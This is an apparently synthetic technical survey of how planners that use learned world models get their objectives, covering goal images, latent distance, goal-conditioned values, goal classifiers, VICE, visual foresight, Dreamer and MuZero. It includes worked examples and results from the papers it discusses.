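# Reward-free and reward-based objectives for world models: goal images, goal classifiers and learned values

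## Planning with a world model, and where a reward can enter

A world model is a learned model that predicts the next observation, or an encoding of it, from the current observation and an action. Researchers train such models on recordings, such as camera frames of a robot arm pushing blocks, together with the motor command for each frame. A robot with a trained world model can predict the result of a movement before making it, but it needs something besides the prediction to prefer one movement over another. Tian, Nair and colleagues (2020) wrote in *Model-Based Visual Planning with Self-Supervised Functional Distances* that their predictive model "has no notion of whether the predicted outcomes are desirable".

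Researchers have supplied the planner's objective in two broad ways. Some give the system a goal image, a picture of the outcome they want, when they use it, and the system searches for actions whose predicted result resembles the picture. Researchers usually call these systems reward-free. Others train or steer the system with numerical scores for outcomes. These scores can come from a reward recorded with the data, a classifier fitted to examples of success, or a learned estimate of future reward. How much the two approaches differ depends on what a reward is and how a planner uses it.

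### States, rewards and values

The vocabulary comes from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning that deals with choosing actions over time. At each time step $t$ the world is in some state $s_t$, the agent takes an action $a_t$, and the world moves to a new state $s_{t+1}$. A policy is a rule for picking actions. A reward $r_t$ is a number that scores a single moment: 1 when the block is in its place, say, and 0 at all other times. The agent's aim is a large return, which is the sum of the rewards still to come, with later rewards counting for less:

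$$G_t = r_t + \gamma r_{t+1} + \gamma^2 r_{t+2} + \dots$$

The discount factor $\gamma$, a number between 0 and 1, sets how quickly rewards lose value the later they arrive. At $\gamma = 0$, only the immediate reward counts. In an example from the survey *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) with $\gamma = 0.99$, a reward of 1 that arrives after 15 steps is worth 0.86 now, and the same reward after 17 steps is worth 0.84. Discounting therefore favours the quicker route even when both routes end in the same place.

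A value function $V(s)$ estimates the return that an agent can expect from state $s$ onwards. The optimal value $V^*(s)$ is the return under the best possible policy. The Q-function $Q(s,a)$ gives the value of taking action $a$ first and acting well afterwards. Both functions summarize long-term return in one number, which is useful to a planner that can look only a few steps ahead.

None of these definitions specifies where the reward comes from. Textbooks usually present it as coming from the environment, but in practice a programmer writes a function that computes it.

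### One planning cycle with a goal image

A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels holds about 150,000 numbers, most of them irrelevant to where the block is. Many world models therefore compress first. An encoder turns the observation $o_t$ into a much shorter vector, the latent $z_t$, and a second network, the predictor or dynamics model, works entirely in latents:

$$z_t = \mathrm{enc}(o_t), \qquad \hat z_{t+1} = \mathrm{pred}(\hat z_t, a_t).$$

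The hat marks a prediction. In a joint-embedding predictive architecture (JEPA), training compares the predicted latent with the encoding of the frame that followed, without reconstructing pixels. *LeWorldModel* (Maes, Le Lidec and colleagues, 2026) presents a small example, LeWM, with 15 million parameters. It encodes each frame as 192 numbers and learns from recorded frames and actions without reward labels.

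Given a goal image, its planner goes through the following cycle.

1. Encode the current camera frame as $z_1$ and the goal image as $z_g$.
2. Draw 300 candidate action sequences from a Gaussian (bell-curve) distribution. Each sequence has five blocks of five actions, so it covers 25 steps in the environment.
3. Run the predictor along every sequence, one block at a time, to get a predicted final latent $\hat z_H$.
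4. Give every sequence a goal cost, here the squared distance $\lVert \hat z_H - z_g \rVert^2$ between the predicted latent and the goal's latent.
5. Keep the 30 cheapest sequences, refit the Gaussian to them, and draw 300 new ones. Repeat up to 30 times on the block-pushing task Push-T, and 10 times on the other tasks.
6. Execute the plan at the centre of the final Gaussian, take a new camera frame, and begin again.

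Steps 2 to 5 are the cross-entropy method (CEM). Planning, acting and then replanning is called model predictive control (MPC). On Push-T, a single cycle can score 9,000 sequences, and Maes and colleagues report that it takes less than a second. The encoder and predictor weights stay fixed throughout.

LeWM executes all 25 steps of its plan before replanning, while many MPC planners execute only the first action. PLDM, an earlier JEPA planner from *Learning from Reward-Free Offline Data* (Sobal, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), replans after every action. It adds up the distance to the goal over all predicted steps instead of using only the distance at the last step. Both systems have to keep the planning horizon short because the predictor takes its own output as input, so its errors accumulate as the rollout gets longer.

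The goal cost in step 4 is the raw latent distance, and it is the only part of the cycle that favours one outcome over another. CEM keeps the 30 candidates with the lowest costs, so only their ranking matters. A badly scaled goal cost can therefore guide the search just as well, provided that better plans still get lower costs.

MPC in its general form, as *Reinforcement Learning* sets it out, looks for the action sequence that maximises

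$$\sum_{h=0}^{H-1} R(s_{t+h}, a_{t+h}) \; + \; \hat V(s_{t+H}),$$

that is, the rewards predicted inside the horizon plus an estimate of the value of the state where the plan stops. LeWM's planner fits this form. Set all the rewards inside the horizon to zero, put $-\lVert \hat z_H - z_g \rVert^2$ in the place of $\hat V$, and the two procedures coincide. Raw latent distance thus does the job of a value function. It stands in for everything that lies beyond the last predicted step, although nobody has trained it to do so.

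### No reward still leaves an objective

Sobal and colleagues write that PLDM uses rewards "neither explicitly nor implicitly". A few paragraphs earlier, they define its test task by a reward function that equals 1 if the agent's state is the goal state and 0 otherwise. Both statements are correct. The encoder and predictor never train on a reward, but a reward function fully describes the task the planner then carries out.

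The usual formal definition of a decision problem lists states, actions, transitions and a reward function, but *Reinforced Planning with Latent World Models* (2026) replaces the reward function with a goal state. *Reinforcement Learning* goes further and allows a dense reward that measures the similarity between embeddings of the state and the goal. It also describes an agent that computes rewards internally by comparing its state with its goal. On that reading, the negative of the raw latent distance is a reward.

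The objective is separate from the world model, so an engineer can replace it without changing the model. Sobal and colleagues showed this by flipping the sign of PLDM's cost. With the same encoder and predictor, and no retraining, the agent then moved away from the state it had previously sought.

If a goal defines a reward, it also defines an optimal value, and a short derivation gives it. Suppose that actions have certain results, that the agent receives 1 on standing at the goal $g$ and 0 anywhere else, and that the episode ends at the goal. Take any path that first reaches $g$ after $k$ steps. Its return is

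$$G = 0 + \gamma \cdot 0 + \dots + \gamma^{k-1} \cdot 0 + \gamma^{k} \cdot 1 = \gamma^k .$$

Since $\gamma$ is less than 1, every additional step multiplies the return by a number below 1 and makes it smaller. The best path is therefore the shortest one. Write $d(s,g)$ for the smallest number of steps that leads from $s$ to $g$. Then

$$V^*(s,g) = \gamma^{\,d(s,g)} .$$

The value is 1 at the goal, where $d = 0$, and 0 at any state with no route to the goal. The formula satisfies the Bellman equation, a one-step condition that any optimal value must meet, because the best action from a state $d$ steps away leads to a state $d-1$ steps away, and $\gamma \cdot \gamma^{d-1} = \gamma^d$. Taking the logarithm of the value recovers the number of steps, $d = \log_\gamma V^*$. This function is called a goal-conditioned value function because it takes the goal as a second input, which lets one function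 serve many goals.

Authors place the reward slightly differently. Tian and colleagues pay it for the transition into the goal and obtain $Q(s,a,g) = \gamma^{d(s,a,g)}$, where $d$ counts the steps that remain after action $a$. Destrade, Bounou and colleagues (2026), in *Value-guided action planning with JEPA world models*, charge a cost of 1 for every step spent away from the goal. The value then becomes

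$$-(1 + \gamma + \dots + \gamma^{d-1}) = -\frac{1-\gamma^d}{1-\gamma},$$

which falls as $d$ grows, just as $\gamma^d$ does. All these versions put states in the same order.

Two of the assumptions need care in practice. Two camera images almost never match exactly, so benchmarks count getting close to the goal as success. In PLDM's navigation task, the agent succeeds when it comes within 1.4 pixels of the goal in an image 64 pixels wide, and $d$ is then the number of steps to the edge of that region. The formula also changes if the arrival time $T$ is random, because the value is then the average of $\gamma^T$, which differs from $\gamma$ raised to the average time. With $\gamma = 0.9$, an equal chance of arriving in 2 or 20 steps has a value of 0.47, whereas a certain arrival in 10 steps has a value of 0.35, even though the random arrival takes 11 steps on average.

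### Two rooms joined by a door

If an obstacle is in the way, a state that is closer to the goal in space can need more steps to reach it. For example, suppose a straight wall with one door divides a floor into two rooms. The goal is one unit to the right of the wall, and state A is directly opposite, one unit to the left, so they are 2 units apart. The door is $\sqrt{24}$ units (about 4.9) along the wall from the point between them, so by Pythagoras it is 5 units from both A and the goal. If a step covers one unit, the route from A through the door takes 10 steps. State B is in the same room as the goal, 6 units away with nothing between them, so the route from B takes 6 steps.

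| Where a plan ends | Straight-line distance to goal | Steps to goal | Value, $\gamma = 0.9$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| State A, behind the wall | 2 | 10 | 0.35 |
| State B, in the goal's room | 6 | 6 | 0.53 |
| In the doorway | 5 | 5 | 0.59 |
| Pressed against the wall, opposite the goal | 1 | 10 | 0.35 |

If an encoder's latents faithfully reproduced the floor plan, raw latent distance would rank A above B. The value ranks B higher, at 0.53 against 0.35 for A.

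The last two rows show the effect on a planner. Suppose the agent starts at A and plans 5 steps ahead. It can reach the doorway, at a distance of 5 from the goal, or the wall, at a distance of 1. A planner that minimizes raw distance chooses the wall, and it makes the same choice when it replans from there, so the agent stays put. This can happen even with a flawless world model that correctly predicts that the agent can't walk through walls, because the error is entirely in the cost. With a horizon of 10 steps, the planner avoids this error because some candidate reaches the goal and scores zero. Distance misleads when the goal lies beyond the horizon, because the cost then has to account for the part of the route that the rollout doesn't cover.

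A real system, LeWM, behaves much like this on Two-Room, a version of the two-room benchmark that Sobal and colleagues built for PLDM. *Decision-Metric Alignment in Latent World Models* (Wang, Zuo and colleagues, 2026) reports that LeWM succeeds 87% of the time when goals are about 25 steps away, the length of its planning horizon. *Long-Horizon Planning with Latent World Models via Graph Anchors* (Sakib, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) reports that success dropped to 31% with goals 75 steps away. The agent stalled against the dividing wall, and only a third of its decisions brought it closer to the goal.

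Sakib and colleagues also tested the cost without running a planner. They linked recorded frames into a graph, took a state a given number of links from a goal, and compared two of its neighbours, one of which was truly nearer the goal. One link from the goal, latent distance identified the nearer neighbour 99% of the time. At six links it was right 50% of the time, no better than chance. On this simple map, searching with twice the horizon and more than three times the samples did help, as the example above suggests, and success reached 77%. In a larger maze, the same search succeeded only 28% of the time.

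The assumption that latents copy the floor plan is a simplification, and one measurement goes against it. *The Evaluation Protocol Determines the Result* (2026) compared pairs of positions at equal physical distance in one LeWM encoder and found that pairs on opposite sides of the wall were 1.79 times as far apart in latent space as pairs in the same room, so the wall does affect latent distance. The figure comes from a single checkpoint, and nobody repeated the measurement after later corrections to the pipeline. Even at face value, it would not change the example's result, because multiplying A's 2 units by 1.79 gives about 3.6, still well below B's 6.

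*Latent World Models Should Plan with Distances Along the Latent Manifold* (2026) suggests that a stretch of this kind is not enough because the latents encode a map's layout, but straight-line distances between them reflect it poorly. In the paper's two-room maps, the latent cost follows physical distance only close to the goal. Methods that rebuild a map from each latent's nearest neighbours recover the layout well, with rank correlations to true position distances between 0.81 and 0.92. Methods that keep straight-line structure fold the space onto itself and reach at most 0.52.

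$\gamma^d$ is still not an easy replacement. In the example it came from counting steps on a drawing, but a real system has to learn it from data. Destrade and colleagues point out that the formula itself makes this difficult, because the differences between values shrink far from the goal. At $\gamma = 0.9$, the values at 6 and 7 steps from the goal differ by 0.053, while those at 50 and 51 steps differ by 0.0005. A network's ordinary errors can easily exceed the second difference, so a learned value can also fail to indicate the direction of a distant goal. Moving $\gamma$ closer to 1 slows the shrinking but doesn't stop it.

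### Four questions for placing a method

Papers use "reward-free" to mean different things, so the label is not a reliable way to sort these methods. In *Fast LeWorldModel* (2026), it means that the data consists of recorded observations and actions without reward labels. Sobal and colleagues also use the term to describe the data, so they count several methods as reward-free even though those methods learn value functions from rewards computed after the data is collected. In *Reward-free World Models for Online Imitation Learning*, Li, Huang and Su (2024) mean that their model has no separate network for predicting reward, although it does have a Q-function that learns from expert demonstrations and is trained jointly with the encoder and the dynamics.

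We can learn more about a method by asking four questions than by relying on its label. The questions make it easier to compare methods when papers use the same word differently, but they aren't a standard taxonomy.

1. Who or what decides that an outcome is good?
2. Does that information enter before, during or after the model's training, or only at test time?
3. Does its gradient change the encoder or the dynamics?
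4. Does it serve one task or any goal?

A person often specifies the goal by picking a picture, labelling photographs of success or writing a reward function. A script can also do it. In LeWM's tests, the goal image is a frame from the same recording as the starting frame, 25 steps later on most tasks. This guarantees that the goal is reachable and looks like the training data, which may not be true of a photograph taken by a user. Hindsight relabelling requires no human judgement. The algorithm takes a state that a trajectory happened to reach and treats it as if it had been the goal, which yields a reward of 1 on arrival. Such rewards carry information about which states can follow which others, and how soon, but not about which states anyone wants.

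The work needed to change an objective depends on when the objective enters the system. A new goal image requires one run of the encoder, whereas a new reward function may require relabeling the data and more training.

The third question is what the model learns to represent. Gradient descent computes how each of a network's weights affects an error and adjusts the weights to reduce it. If the error concerns reward or value and its gradient reaches the encoder, the latents come to hold whatever helps predict reward. This can help with objective mismatch. *Reinforcement Learning* describes this problem as one in which a model uses its limited capacity to predict the background, because the background fills most of the image, and neglects a small object that matters for control.

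*VPFlow* (2026) is the extreme case, training its encoder and dynamics only to predict returns, with no loss for predicting the next latent. On 30 datasets from OGBench, a benchmark suite for goal-reaching, it planned substantially better than planners trained to predict latents, although its own next-latent predictions were much worse. Adding a loss for state prediction fixed the predictions but made planning worse. Such a model depends on its training task, so its task can't be reversed by flipping a sign, as PLDM's could.

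The fourth question separates a value tied to one reward function from one that takes the goal as an input. The table gives the usual answers for five ways of adding a preference.

| Source of the preference | Who or what decides | When it enters | Gradient into encoder or dynamics? | One task or any goal? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goal image with raw latent distance | Whoever picks the image | Test time only | No | Any goal that an image can show |
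| Goal classifier | Whoever supplies the examples of success | Usually after the model's training | Usually no | The task in the examples |
| Value learned by hindsight relabelling | The relabelling rule in training; whoever picks the goal at test time | During or after training, and again at test time | Depends on the design | Any goal |
| Value learned from task reward | Whoever writes the reward function | Usually during training | Usually yes | One task |
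| Value probe used only for measurement | The experimenter who chooses what to measure | After training; it never reaches the planner | No | None: it steers nothing |

Whether a learned value shapes the world model's latents depends on the design. Tian and colleagues train their value network separately from the dynamics model, so it does not affect the model's predictions. Destrade and colleagues train the encoder itself on the value loss, so that the distance between two latents approximates the number of steps between the corresponding states. Both methods learn from trajectories without reward labels and accept any goal at test time.

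The table includes the value probe because it is easy to mistake for a value that guides planning. A probe is a small model fitted to predict some quantity from frozen latents. A good score shows that the latents contain the information, but not that a planner using raw latent distance can benefit from it. Wang and colleagues compared four versions of LeWM whose probe scores for state and action were within 0.03 of one another, but whose success rates on Push-T ranged from 49.3% to 92.7%.

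The questions also apply to the model of Li and colleagues. An expert's demonstrations determine what is good. They enter during training, their gradient changes both the encoder and the dynamics, and they serve the task that the expert performed. These answers match the row for a value learned from task reward, except that the demonstrator replaces the reward function.

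## 2016 to 2018: Robots plan to pixels and goal images, then to learned goal classifiers

LeWM's planning cycle descends directly from visual foresight, a method developed in robot experiments at Google Brain and the University of California, Berkeley. The researchers let robot arms push objects around at random, trained a network to predict the next camera frames, and used CEM to search for actions whose predicted video showed the result they wanted. Between 2016 and 2018 they kept this scheme but replaced the planner's cost several times, because the robot repeatedly found ways to lower it without doing the task.

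### Random pushes and a clicked pixel

In *Deep Visual Foresight for Planning Robot Motion*, Finn and Levine (2016) trained their model on 50,000 pushing attempts by ten robot arms. Each arm stood over a bin of 10 to 20 objects and moved its gripper to random positions. The recordings contained camera frames, gripper positions and motor commands, but no rewards, goals or object labels.

The network predicts how the pixels of the current frame will move, and builds the next frame by moving them. For each step it outputs a flow map $\hat F_t$, which gives the probability that a pixel at one position moves to another position nearby. Training only compares predicted frames with recorded ones, so the network works out the flow without anyone telling it how objects move. The same map can also carry a single pixel forward. Let $P_t$ be the probability distribution over that pixel's position, with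 all the probability at its known position to begin with. Then

$$P_{t+1} = \hat F_t \odot P_t,$$

where $\odot$ stands for applying the flow map.

A user could state a goal without a goal image by clicking on a pixel of an object and then on the place $g$ where it should go. The planner looked for the actions that maximised $P_H(g)$, the probability that the pixel would be at $g$ when the plan ended. Some earlier systems had used a goal image with learned latents, but according to Finn and Levine, these systems worked only on simple synthetic images or did not generalise to new objects.

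The planner looked only 0.8 seconds ahead, and the first results were modest. In ten pushing tasks, the chosen pixel started 5.1 pixels from its goal on average, in an image 64 pixels wide, and finished 2.5 pixels away. A simple controller that moved the gripper toward the goal, with no predictive model, finished 3.2 pixels away. When the arm passed in front of an object, the tracked point could jump onto the arm, and the robot then moved its arm to the goal and left the object behind.

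The probability of arrival is also a poor guide to a distant goal. Suppose the goal is 20 pixels away and a plan can move the object by at most 8. A good push leaves it 12 pixels away and a bad one leaves it 28 pixels away, but both have almost no chance of reaching the goal, so the planner can't tell them apart. Ebert, Finn and colleagues (2017), in *Self-Supervised Visual Planning with Temporal Skip Connections*, replaced the probability with the expected distance to the goal $d_g$, summed over all $T$ predicted steps:

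$$c = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \mathbb{E}_{\hat d_t \sim P_t}\left[\lVert \hat d_t - d_g \rVert_2\right].$$

This is the designated-pixel distance. Changing only the cost function, with the same video model, reduced the average final distance from 25.9 to 9.2 pixels on objects from the training set and from 24.6 to 17.5 on new ones. The test had only 20 configurations and the results varied widely, but the improvement on training-set objects is large.

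The same paper introduced a video model that can recover an object in its predictions after the arm has hidden it. The new model did no better than the old one on this benchmark, but it helped when the robot had to push one object around another. In a later test of eight such arrangements, the robot brought the object 10.6 pixels closer to its goal with the new model, compared with 0.8 pixels with the old one.

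### Why comparing pixels with a goal image fails

A more obvious way to set a goal is to photograph the finished arrangement and minimise the squared difference between the predicted frame and the photograph. *Visual Foresight* (Ebert, Finn and colleagues, 2018), which brought the project's parts together, explains why this often fails. The arm and its shadows cover far more of the image than a small object, so they account for most of the difference. The planner moves the arm to where it appears in the photograph, regardless of where the object ends up.

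Suppose, for example, that the arm covers 400 pixels, the object covers 20, and the cost is the number of pixels that differ from the goal image. An arm in the wrong place adds 800 to the cost, 400 for where it is and 400 for where it should be, while an object in the wrong place adds 40. A plan that puts the arm in the right place but never touches the object therefore has a cost of 40, whereas a plan that puts the object exactly in place but leaves the arm elsewhere has a cost of 800.

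A second fault is that the object's share of the cost doesn't fall until the object overlaps its place in the photograph. If the robot pushes the object halfway to its goal, the object still adds 40. *Robustness via Retrying* (Ebert, Dasari and colleagues, 2018) describes this problem and adds that video models produce blurry frames, which can make the pixel difference meaningless.

Their solution uses the goal image to find the object instead of comparing whole pictures. The user marks the object's pixel in the start image, $d_0$, and in the goal image, $d_g$. A second network then performs registration, which means matching the points of one image with those of another. It compares the current frame with each of the two marked images and outputs a field of displacements, $\hat F_{0\leftarrow t}$ or $\hat F_{g\leftarrow t}$. The planner reads the fields only around the marked points, so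 it ignores the arm and other objects:

$$\hat d_{0,t} = d_0 + \hat F_{0\leftarrow t}(d_0), \qquad \hat d_{g,t} = d_g + \hat F_{g\leftarrow t}(d_g).$$

Both results estimate where the object is now. The planner computes the designated-pixel distance from each estimate, which gives two costs, $c_0$ and $c_g$, and combines them:

$$c = \lambda_0 c_0 + \lambda_g c_g, \qquad \lambda_i = \frac{1/e_i}{1/e_0 + 1/e_g}.$$

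Here $e_i$ is the colour difference between the marked pixel and the pixel the network matched to it. If $e_0$ is 0.3 and $e_g$ is 0.1, the start image gets a weight of 0.25 and the goal image 0.75. The start image usually gives the better match early in a push, and the goal image does near the end, so the weights shift as the object moves. Two objects of the same colour can still cause errors. The registration network needs no labels, because it learns by matching frames from the same random recordings used to train the video model.

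Ebert, Dasari and colleagues tested the idea on 15 short pushes of about 15 cm and 20 long ones of about 30 cm. All three systems used CEM to minimise designated-pixel distance and differed only in how they tracked the object.

| How the planner finds the object | Short pushes | Long pushes |
|---|---|---|
| The video model's own earlier predictions | 83% | 20% |
| An off-the-shelf visual tracker | 83% | 45% |
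| Registration to the start and goal images | 83% | 66% |

A push counted as a success if the object ended within about 7.5 cm of the goal. That is half the length of a short push, so the short test left little room for the methods to differ. On long pushes, errors in the object's estimated position accumulate, and a planner that has lost the object can't correct its mistakes. The gap between the tracker and registration was only about four pushes out of 20, and the two performed about equally well when the robot could also grasp, so the evidence for tracking the object at all is stronger than the evidence for this particular method.

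In *Visual Foresight*, a single video model handled 16 tasks, including grasping objects and folding cloth. It brought the chosen pixel within 15 pixels of its goal in 75% of trials, compared with 19% for a scripted controller that grasped the object and carried it across. *How to Train Your Robot with Deep Reinforcement Learning; Lessons We've Learned* (2021) attributes the model's flexibility to keeping knowledge of physics largely separate from knowledge of goals. It also notes, as a limitation, that the robots collected data in specially prepared bins, with tilted edges to keep objects from falling out.

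Newer planners such as LeWM predict latents instead of video, partly because repeated rollouts in pixels take a lot of computation, as *QQWorld* (2026) explains. *LaLa-World* (Song, Gu and colleagues, 2026) compared the two approaches using the same data and image encoder. Its latent model planned about as well as a video-generation model, but took a sixth of the compute to train and planned 13.9 times as fast. World action models, the subject of *From World Models to World Action Models* (2026), still use video prediction and combine it with generating the robot's actions.

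### A goal learned from five photographs

Clicked pixels and goal images both specify fixed positions, but a person who wants the fork to the right of the plate may not care where the plate is. Xie, Singh and colleagues (2018), in *Few-Shot Goal Inference for Visuomotor Learning and Planning*, used a goal classifier for such tasks. It takes an image $o$ and outputs $f(o;\theta)$, the estimated probability that the image shows success, where $\theta$ are the network's weights.

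An ordinary classifier needs many labelled images for every new task, including images of failures. If it were trained only on successes, it could get every example right by always answering yes. Xie and colleagues wanted users to supply just a few successes, so they used meta-training, which means training a network on many tasks so that it can learn a new one quickly.

1. Choose a training task, such as putting one object to the left of another, and take a few images of success, $o_1, \dots, o_K$.
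2. Adjust the weights by one gradient step on those images:
$$\theta' = \theta - \alpha \nabla_\theta \sum_{k=1}^{K} L\big(1, f(o_k;\theta)\big).$$
3. Test the adjusted classifier on other images of the same task, both successes and failures.
4. Change the starting weights $\theta$ to reduce the errors in step 3.

The loss $L$ grows as the classifier gives less probability to the correct label, and $\alpha$ sets the step size. Training on the failures in step 3 gives the network starting weights from which a step on successes alone produces a useful classifier. For a new task, the user supplies five images of success, and the system repeats only step 2.

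Meta-training used 122 labelled tasks, each with about 25 successes and 45 failures. The researchers placed the arm at random in every image and added unrelated objects to about a third of them, so the classifier could learn to ignore both.

During planning, the classifier scores the frames that the video model predicts. To guard against false positives, the planner gives a frame no reward if its estimated probability of success is below a threshold, and a reward equal to that probability if it is above. As a result, a plan that makes progress without passing the threshold gets the same score as one that does nothing.

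On a real robot, Xie and colleagues tested 20 arrangement tasks with objects that the classifier had never seen. They compared it with pixel distance and with distance in the latents of an autoencoder, a network that compresses an image and then reconstructs it. Both alternatives measured distance to the closest of the same five examples. The classifier succeeded substantially more often on average. About half of its failures on single arrangements came from the planner or the video model, and the researchers estimated that the planner could complete at least 85% of these tasks with a suitable objective. Unfamiliar objects in the background were the most common source of failure.

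They also used the classifier as a reward for reinforcement learning in two simulations, without a video model. In a navigation game, the agent reached the right object in 78% of trials with the classifier, 44% with latent distance and 33% with pixel distance. In a rope-arranging task, the median error was 0.27 with the classifier, 0.54 with pixel distance and 0.59 with latent distance. A reward computed from the rope's true position gave 0.16. The latents in this early test came from an autoencoder, which has to preserve the whole picture, including the arm, so the poor results for latent distance don't directly apply to JEPA latents.

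| Cost | What the user supplies for a new task | Labels needed beforehand | Goals it suits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Designated-pixel distance | Clicks on the object and its destination | None | Moving a visible object to a fixed place |
| Registration | The same, plus a goal image | None | The same, over longer pushes |
| Goal classifier | About five images of success | Successes and failures for many related tasks | Relative arrangements, wherever the arm and objects are |

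*End-to-End Robotic Reinforcement Learning without Reward Engineering* (Singh, Yang and colleagues, 2019) gives another example of what a classifier adds. The robot has to put a book into any empty slot on a shelf. A goal image would show the book in one particular slot, but a classifier can count any empty slot as success. The trained robot usually chose the nearest one.

### How an optimiser finds a classifier's mistakes

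On most of the rope tasks that went badly, the classifier gave a high score even though the rope was in the wrong shape. Reinforcement learning had found images that the classifier wrongly classified as successes.

Even a classifier that is very accurate on ordinary test images can have this problem, because a planner selects the images with the highest scores. The planner in *Robustness via Retrying* considers 800 action sequences for each plan. Suppose one sequence in 1,000 would succeed and the classifier wrongly accepts one failure in 200. If the sequences were independent, the candidates would include an average of 0.8 real successes and 4 false ones, so more than 80% of the outcomes the classifier accepted would be mistakes. CEM would then draw its next candidates near those mistakes.

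The classifier can make more errors as a policy trains, because the agent keeps changing its behaviour and reaches states unlike any in the classifier's training data. Singh and colleagues point out that a fixed set of failure examples prevents this only if it covers the whole range of possible states. A threshold removes uncertain false positives but not confident ones.

*Variational Inverse Control with Events* (Fu, Singh and colleagues, 2018) proposed VICE, which keeps correcting the classifier while the agent learns. In each round, the agent acts, the classifier learns to distinguish the user's examples of success from the states the agent just visited, and the agent improves its policy using the updated classifier. If the agent reaches a state that the classifier wrongly scores as a success, that state becomes a negative example in the next round and its score falls. VICE trains a policy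 directly and doesn't use a world model.

There is an obvious objection: once the agent starts succeeding, real successes also become negative examples. VICE deals with this through the form of its classifier:

$$D(s,a) = \frac{p_\theta(s,a)}{p_\theta(s,a) + \pi(a \mid s)}.$$

Here $p_\theta$ is the learned score for success, and $\pi(a \mid s)$ is the probability that the current policy takes action $a$ in state $s$. If a state and action appear equally often among the examples and the agent's own visits, the best output is $D = 1/2$. That requires $p_\theta = \pi$, so the score doesn't have to fall to zero. The reward is

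$$\log D - \log(1-D) = \log p_\theta(s,a) - \log \pi(a \mid s),$$

because $1-D = \pi/(p_\theta+\pi)$ and the denominators cancel. The first term rewards likely success, and the second encourages the agent to keep its actions varied. Fu and colleagues acknowledge that their justification is approximate because it ignores how a changing policy affects which states the agent visits.

Three simulated experiments compared VICE with a fixed classifier and with a true yes-or-no reward for being in the goal region. In one, a four-legged robot had to crawl to a goal 3 metres away. It finished an average of 0.64 metres from the goal with VICE, 1.61 metres with the true reward and 2.71 metres with the fixed classifier. VICE also beat both alternatives at pushing an object. In a simple maze it beat the fixed classifier, but the true reward did best. VICE probably beat the true reward on the harder tasks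 because its learned score can rise as the agent approaches the goal, while the true reward stays at zero until the agent arrives.

VICE needed between 500 and 10,000 examples of success in these tests, and its original training method needs too much practice for most real robots. Singh and colleagues adapted it to reuse old experience and to occasionally show a person the new state that the classifier rates most highly and ask whether it is a success. This uses questions efficiently because only a state with a high score can be a harmful false positive. Each task used 80 success images, 25 to 75 questions and 1.5 to 4 hours of robot time. The table gives success rates over ten trials.

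| Task | Fixed classifier | Adapted VICE | Questions only | VICE with questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Push a mug onto a coaster | 0% | 0% | 60% | 100% |
| Drape a cloth over a box | 0% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Put a book on a shelf | 0% | 60% | 0% | 100% |

The fixed classifier failed completely at all three tasks. Using the agent's own states as negative examples was enough for the cloth task, but the agent also needed a person's answers to succeed reliably at the other two.

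### What the classifier changed

The four questions show that the classifier changed how visual foresight judges outcomes, not how its video model is trained. With designated pixels, a person decides at test time what is good, and no part of the system trains on that judgement. In the robot system of Xie and colleagues, the people who labelled the 122 tasks and the user who supplies five images decide what is good. Their labels train the classifier, but its gradient never reaches the video model. The adjusted classifier serves one task, although the same starting weights can be adjusted for many related ones.

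The dynamics model remains reward-free because its data and training contain no reward labels, but the planner's objective is now reward-based because it maximises a score from a network trained on labels of success and failure. Robot learning still uses success classifiers. Other researchers looked for planning objectives that needed no such labels, including Tian and colleagues, who compared their learned distances with visual foresight.

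## 2018 to 2025: World models trained with reward and value

The robots in visual foresight had no reward to learn from unless a person supplied examples of success. In video games and simulated robot tasks, the program that runs the environment can compute a reward at every step. From 2018 onwards, researchers used these settings to build world models that learn to predict reward, and sometimes value as well. The systems differ in which errors train the encoder and dynamics model, and in whether the agent searches for actions at each step or learns a policy in advance.

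### Dreamer learns a policy from imagined rollouts

PlaNet, from 2018, planned with CEM, as visual foresight did. It learned latent dynamics together with observation and reward models (Mylonas and Spyropoulos, 2026, *Learning Latent Goal Costs for Visual World-Model Planning with an Expanding Curriculum*). Its planner needed no goal image because it selected the action sequences with the highest total predicted reward. It did not account for anything after the last predicted step.

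Dreamer followed in 2019 and replaced the search with a learned policy. *Reinforcement Learning* calls this background planning, since most of the computation happens before the agent has to act. The policy network (the actor) learns alongside a value function (the critic). *Mastering Atari with Discrete World Models* (Hafner, Lillicrap and colleagues, 2020) describes a second version, DreamerV2, which plays Atari video games. Its training repeats five steps.

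1. Train the world model on recorded frames, actions and rewards.
2. Start from the latents of recorded frames, let the actor choose actions, and let the model predict the next 15 latents and rewards.
3. Train the critic to predict the return from each imagined state.
4. Train the actor to choose actions that lead to higher returns.
5. Run the actor in the real game and add what happens to the recordings.

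In a full run, DreamerV2 learned from 468 billion imagined states, roughly 10,000 times the number of real inputs it received.

The reward enters the world model through its loss. Write $x_t$ for the frame and $m_t$ for the model's state, which combines a memory of the past, $h_t$, with the current latent, $z_t$. The loss at each step is

$$-\ln p(x_t \mid m_t) - \ln p(r_t \mid m_t) - \ln p(\gamma_t \mid m_t) + \beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big[q(z_t \mid h_t, x_t)\,\Vert\,p(z_t \mid h_t)\big].$$

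DreamerV2 trains its world model with a loss that penalizes errors in reconstructing the frame, predicting the reward, and predicting whether the episode continues ($\gamma_t$). The loss also includes a KL term, which measures how much the latent inferred from the frame differs from the latent predicted without it. This term trains the dynamics and pushes the encoder towards latents that are easy to predict. Gradients from all these terms reach the encoder, but DreamerV2 stops gradients from the actor and critic before they reach it.

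The reward contributes little to this loss. DreamerV2 models pixels and rewards as Gaussians with the same fixed variance, so apart from constants, the image term is half the sum of squared errors over $64 \times 64 = 4{,}096$ grey pixels, and the reward term is half of one squared error. An error in the predicted reward therefore adds only as much to the loss as an equally large error in a single pixel. Reconstruction makes the latents carry everything about the observation, as *MuDreamer* (2024) explains, including scenery irrelevant to the score.

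### MuZero and value equivalence

MuZero, a game-playing agent that DeepMind introduced in 2019, uses a model that predicts the reward, value and policy at each imagined step. A tree search uses these predictions to explore the most promising sequences of moves. Only the losses on these predictions shape the model's latents. No loss requires the model to reconstruct frames or to match a predicted latent to the encoding of the next frame.

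Grimm (2020), in *The Value Equivalence Principle for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, gives a theory of why this can work. Planning with values uses the model only to compute Bellman updates, which combine the immediate reward with the discounted value of the next state:

$$(\mathcal{T}_\pi v)(s) = \mathbb{E}\big[\,r(s,a) + \gamma\, v(s')\,\big], \qquad a \sim \pi(\cdot \mid s).$$

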